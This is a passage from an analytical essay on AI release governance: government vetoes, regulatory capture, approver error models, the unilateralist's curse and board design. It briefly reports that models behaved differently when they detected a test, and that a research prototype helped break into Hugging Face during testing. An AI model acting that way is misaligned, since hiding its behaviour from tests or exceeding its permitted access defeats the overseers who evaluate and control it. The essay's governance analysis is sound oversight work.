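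Delay is a more practical objection. If an agency took 30 days to review each model and a company released six major models a year in succession, the company's newest model would be awaiting approval for about half the year. This would also delay security teams that could use the model to repair software. The agency could shorten the wait by examining models during training and by leaving minor updates and urgent repairs to the company. The two American interventions in 2026 each lasted less than three weeks, a short time compared with the months companies spend preparing a major launch. But the agency would need a deadline, and Congress would have to decide whether a model could launch if the agency missed it.

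Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they supervise. Few people understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer or might want to. Paul Christiano, who reportedly works for CAISI and sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board, is also on the list of possible scientific advisers to SAFA. Experts told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Congress could pay officials more, fund the agency through a levy on all developers and make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. These measures would help, but an agency that excluded everyone with ties to a developer would struggle to hire competent staff.

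The events of 2026 best support the objection that a government could misuse power over model releases for political ends. The Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts when it acted against Fable 5, so outsiders could not tell whether it was worried about the model or punishing the company. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may tell its users. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other.

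Transformer and the Center for American Progress want Congress to create a formal power to block models. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a judge. It would probably face a free speech challenge, since American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, but a narrow law with those protections would have a better chance of surviving than a secret process. It would also make misuse easier to detect than it is today, when an administration can pressure a company in private.

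A government can also misuse its influence to push AI companies to move faster. Austin reports that Trump threatened them with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. A company whose only safety check was a federal agency would lose that check if the agency's leaders wanted faster launches. Outside approval is therefore safer when it adds to a company's own veto than when it replaces it.

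### Models that stay inside the company

Most outside bodies examine a model because its developer plans to release it, so they often have little say over internal deployment.

| Outside body | When it sees a model | If it objects | Reach over internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK and US testing institutes | Usually shortly before release | The company decides | By invitation |
| METR | When a company shares its evidence | It can publish its criticism | By invitation |
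| Embedded evaluators | During development and use | The company decides | Yes, but without a veto |
| SAFA (planned) | Before release | Not settled | Not settled |
| Oversight Board | It rules on posts, not models | Meta must obey its ruling on a post | None |
| European Commission | Around release, or when it investigates | It can restrict or withdraw the model | Disputed |
| California | When the company publishes or reports | It can seek penalties if the company broke the rules | Regular summaries of the risks |
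| US Commerce Department | No fixed point | It can require an export licence | Use by foreign employees |

California cannot veto a model's release, but SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these that a company was relying heavily on a dangerous unreleased model, though they could not order it to stop. A company could also start and finish a risky project between two summaries.

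Export controls restrict a company's internal use of its own models mostly as a side effect. Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it would not have stopped American employees from using them to write code or train successor models.

Amodei's proposed law would go much further by requiring a risk assessment before internal deployment and letting the government block development itself. To use that power in time, officials would need to know about a model while the company was still training it, and today they usually depend on the company to tell them.

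## How a second approver changes the errors

If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei proposes, a government agency would join the chief executive, and in some companies a board committee, in deciding whether a model could go ahead. An extra approver may catch a dangerous model that the others missed, but may also block a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, offer a way to weigh these errors against each other. They assume that everyone who judges projects sometimes rejects good ones and accepts bad ones, and ask how an organisation's structure combines those mistakes.

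In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one office and then from the office above it. In a polyarchy, such as a market with several firms, a project that one firm rejects can still go ahead if another accepts it.

### Approval by both or by either

In an invented example, a chief executive approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A board committee is just as accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the chief executive's. If a release needs both approvals, a safe model gets through 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and an unsafe one 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If either approval is enough, the company holds back only the models that both reject.

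| Rule | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One approver | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |

The last row uses the approach in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), which extends the model to larger groups. Three approvers who decide by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than one does, but the company would have to find three who judge independently.

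Whether the committee's consent is worth requiring depends on how common and how harmful unsafe models are. Suppose 50 models in every 1,000 are unsafe. The chief executive alone would release 855 safe models and 10 unsafe ones. If he also needs the committee's consent, the company releases about 770 safe models and two unsafe ones. It gives up 85.5 safe releases to prevent eight unsafe ones, so the rule pays only if an unsafe release does more than about 11 times as much harm as a safe one does good. In general, it pays if:

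*H*/*V* > [(1 − *u*)/*u*] × [*p*(1 − *p*)]/[*q*(1 − *q*)]

*H* is the harm from an unsafe release, *V* is the value of a safe one, and *u* is the share of models that are unsafe. Each approver passes a safe model with probability *p* and an unsafe one with probability *q*. If *u* is 1%, *H* must be about 56 times *V* for a second approver to be worth adding. If *u* is 20%, *H* only has to be 2.25 times *V*.

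In an earlier version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) explain more intuitively that the structures treat a project differently only when the approvers disagree about it. In the example, they would disagree about 171 safe models and 16 unsafe ones, again about 11 to one. If releasing an unsafe model would likely do less than about 11 times as much harm as withholding a safe one, the company does better to release the disputed models. Either approver's consent should then be enough, which could suit minor updates.

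If a safe release is worth $1 billion, requiring the committee's consent is worthwhile when an unsafe release would do at least about $11 billion of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, far above that level. But a company does not pay for all the harm it causes. If a disaster cost the public $100 billion and the company only $5 billion, the company would make more money with one approver, even though adding a second would make the public much safer.

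### The cost of delay

The calculation so far leaves out any loss caused by the committee's review. If waiting for the review reduces the value of every approved safe model by 2%, the harm must be about 12.6 times the value of a safe release instead of 10.7.

The calculation also assumes that the company never releases a safe model the committee rejects. In practice, it would usually test the model again, perhaps add safeguards, and release it later. If a wrongly rejected model loses only a fifth of its value, the threshold falls to about four, even with the 2% loss from waiting. A power to delay is therefore much easier to justify than a power to ban, provided the company uses the delay to find out more.

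Reviews take longest when each approver waits for the previous one to finish, as Sah and Stiglitz point out in their later article. Approvers who work at the same time finish sooner but review some models that another approver will reject. In the example, this would add little work, because a committee that waited for the chief executive would still review 865 of every 1,000 models. If it started when he did, it would do about 16% more reviews.

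An extra approver can also make each approver less careful. In the 1985 version of the model, offices in a hierarchy apply looser standards than competing firms do, because each office knows that another will check its work. Some loosening makes sense, since strict approvers reject many safe models. But if the chief executive and the committee each let through 45% of unsafe models instead of 20%, together they would let through about 20%, the same share as one careful approver.

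### What each approver knows

The gain from the committee depends mostly on whether its mistakes are independent of the chief executive's. A committee whose only source of information is the chief executive's summary will usually be wrong when he is. If it always agrees with him, it delays releases without changing which models the company releases.

Suppose half of the chief executive's mistakes come from misleading tests and half from his misreading of good ones. A committee that studies the full results for itself can correct some of his misreadings, but the misleading tests will mislead it too, so it needs tests of its own to catch those errors. The table is based on the assumptions that a safe release is worth $1 billion, an unsafe one does $50 billion of harm, the committee's review costs 2% of an approved safe model's value, and a rejected model is worth nothing.

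| What the committee uses | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Average net value per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No committee | 90% | 20% | $355 million |
| The chief executive's summary | 90% | 20% | $338 million |
| The same test results, read independently | 85.5% | 12% | $496 million |
| Its own tests as well | 81% | 4% | $654 million |

With these invented figures, the committee that relies on the summary costs the company $17 million per model and prevents nothing. The example shows why it matters that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has no known staff of its own.

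Counting approvals can be misleading for the same reason. When Anthropic's managers rely heavily on a comparison with competitors, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. With the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, that makes four approvals. If the four judged independently, they would let through fewer than one unsafe model in 600, but if they all trust the same report, they might do little better than a single approver. The trustees' power to order an external review is therefore more useful than their approval.

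Even separate testers can make the same mistake if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, Anthropic warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment. A committee that wanted independent evidence would also need records of how staff had used the model.

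The committee would also need to hear from staff. Gadinis points to corporate scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. The committee should be able to question engineers without their managers present, and to record its own view of a model before it hears the chief executive's.

Separate advisers help only if they know enough. Suppose the company replaces the committee with outsiders who judge independently but less accurately, passing 80% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. Requiring their consent would be worthwhile only if an unsafe release did about 28 times as much harm as a safe one did good. The bank studies, which linked powerful risk officers to better results, are consistent with the idea that a checker needs both independence and expertise, though they do not measure the two separately.

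Approvers can also share a bias without sharing any evidence. Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the company's board, and better test results would not remove any bias that comes from holding both seats. Ellen Aprill, an emeritus professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### The unilateralist's curse

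A veto inside one company does less good when other companies can create the same danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person acts if she estimates that the action would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do more harm, one overly optimistic person is enough to make it happen. The larger the group, the more likely it is to include such a person, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

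Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of publishing the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons. The chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. If one company added a committee that cut its own chance to 2%, the chance of at least one release would fall only to 36%. If all five added one, it would fall below 10%.

AI companies' mistakes are not fully independent, because the companies use similar tests and hire from the same small pool of researchers. If all five made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model would stay at 10%. Competition can raise that chance, because a company that sees a competitor release a dangerous model may lower its own standards.

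Inside a company, the same problem appears in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues call it "unilateral spoiling" and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If five bodies in an AI company each had a veto and each wrongly objected to 10% of safe models, they would block 41% of safe models. Adding a third veto to the original two would cut the share of unsafe models released from 4% to 0.8%. But it would also block more safe models, so it would be worthwhile only if the harm from releasing an unsafe model were at least about 48 times the value of releasing a safe one.

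Sah and Stiglitz (1988) describe an economy of many firms as roughly a polyarchy of hierarchies, and the AI industry fits that description. Several people may have to agree before a company releases a model, but a dangerous model reaches the public if any one company releases it. When a company wrongly holds back a safe model, the public loses less than the company does, because a competitor will probably offer something similar. But a veto on a dangerous model fully protects the public only if the other companies hold back too.

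The remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest include sharing evidence within the group and having each member demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, someone acting alone should go ahead on any positive estimate of the action's value, but a member of a group of four should wait for an estimate at least as large as the typical error. An AI company might apply this by asking why its competitors have not released a similar model. If they could have done so and chose not to, the company may have underestimated the danger.

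The group can also vote. The philosophers concede that a vote among only those able to act may be skewed, because it leaves out people who thought the action unwise and so never developed the ability. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have this flaw if only frontier developers could vote. A voluntary agreement can still work for a time. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the pause held until a conference produced guidelines the next February, though the biologists had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

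*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, raises a reasonable objection to this deference. It points out that they themselves doubt whether history supports their argument, and that many people who went against their peers did a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is a good reason to protect employees who report a danger that their managers want to keep quiet, but a weaker reason to let one company publish a model it cannot recall.

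### Ethics boards and internal audit

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, recommends that AI companies organise their checks using the three lines of defence, a risk management model common in banking. The teams that build and launch products manage the risks day to day, while risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, who are independent of senior managers and report to the board, check whether the arrangement works.

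A company with three lines of defence can still have only one approver, because risk staff may only advise and auditors normally examine the process instead of approving each launch. But auditors could check whether a second approver provides a real check. In the invented example, a committee reviewing the models the chief executive had approved would reject about one in nine. If auditors found that a real committee almost never disagreed with him, they should ask whether the models were unusually safe or the committee was relying on his judgement.

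Outsiders could judge the SSC's two formal requests for delay in the same way if OpenAI published how many models the committee had reviewed.

Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier have also examined how an AI company could design an ethics board. Among other things, the company must choose the board's members, give it resources and decide whether its rulings are binding. An independent board that would reduce the share of unsafe models released from 20% to 4% would reduce it only to 12% if the chief executive overruled half of its objections at random. A real chief executive would probably overrule the board most often on the models he most wanted to sell.

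### Money and penalties

Sharma focuses on what happens when a safeguard costs money. He wants a company to specify in advance who can pause a release, what evidence triggers the pause and what must change before work resumes. Without this last requirement, managers can treat the pause as a waiting period and resubmit the same model with the same evidence.

Sharma's proposal that the company should plan for a 90-day delay fits the error model well. A company that can withstand the delay loses less when an approver wrongly stops a safe AI model, so it can accept a stricter approver. He describes the 90 days as a stress test, and a dangerous AI model may need a much longer delay.

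He also wants managers who bypass a safeguard to report the breach promptly to the responsible board committee and produce a plan to correct it, and those who override a pause without permission to face clear penalties. The penalties need to apply even when the launch goes well, because if one model in 20 is unsafe, a manager who ignored the committee would usually cause no harm, and his success would encourage others to do the same.

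Where a founder controls the board, customers may have to impose the penalty. Sharma suggests that they negotiate for notice when promised protections change, a right to have problems fixed and, where possible, a right to end the contract.

### The limits of corporate governance

The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita is more pessimistic about such designs. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he drew lessons from OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. He argued that directors need to be independent of investors and executives, but also need a reason to pursue the company's social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. An independent director without such a reason may approve whatever is proposed.

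Tallarita also recommended more "cognitive distance" on boards, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). The term refers to the difference between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. He thought OpenAI's old board might have had too little because it had many AI experts, and the new one too little because it had more conventional business people. In the terms of Sah and Stiglitz's model, directors with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake. But each may also make more mistakes, so a board would probably do best with a few experts from outside the company and some directors who know other dangerous industries.

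He doubted that any structure could hold back the profit motive for long. Matteo Gatti explains why in his review of the article in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. A competitor can hire the company's staff to work without the same constraints, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. Investors will also tend to prefer companies that have made looser promises. Both problems are versions of the unilateralist's curse, since researchers and money can move to whichever company is most willing to go ahead.

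Gatti asks whether companies could change executives' pay, or appoint directors to represent outside interests and let them veto certain sensitive decisions. He also mentions bonding mechanisms, which make a company pay if it breaks a promise. An AI company might promise a large sum to a charity if it ever released a model without its committee's consent. Bypassing the committee would then be expensive even if nobody sued, though a company in a close race might decide that the launch was worth the price.

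Companies have little experience with the stronger designs. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, counts only three for-profit companies that have ever let guardians of their mission override investors. One failed, one had already been through a crisis, and the third was Anthropic. Three companies are too few to estimate how often such guardians would catch an unsafe model.

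Tallarita warns that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic risk and that governments will have to use legal controls like those on nuclear weapons. A board can usually deal with the unexpected because it controls the company's assets, but that control helps little if the company cannot turn off its own AI. Every calculation about approvers assumes that a model does no harm before release, but OpenAI's research prototype helped break into Hugging Face during a test, when nobody had asked to release it.
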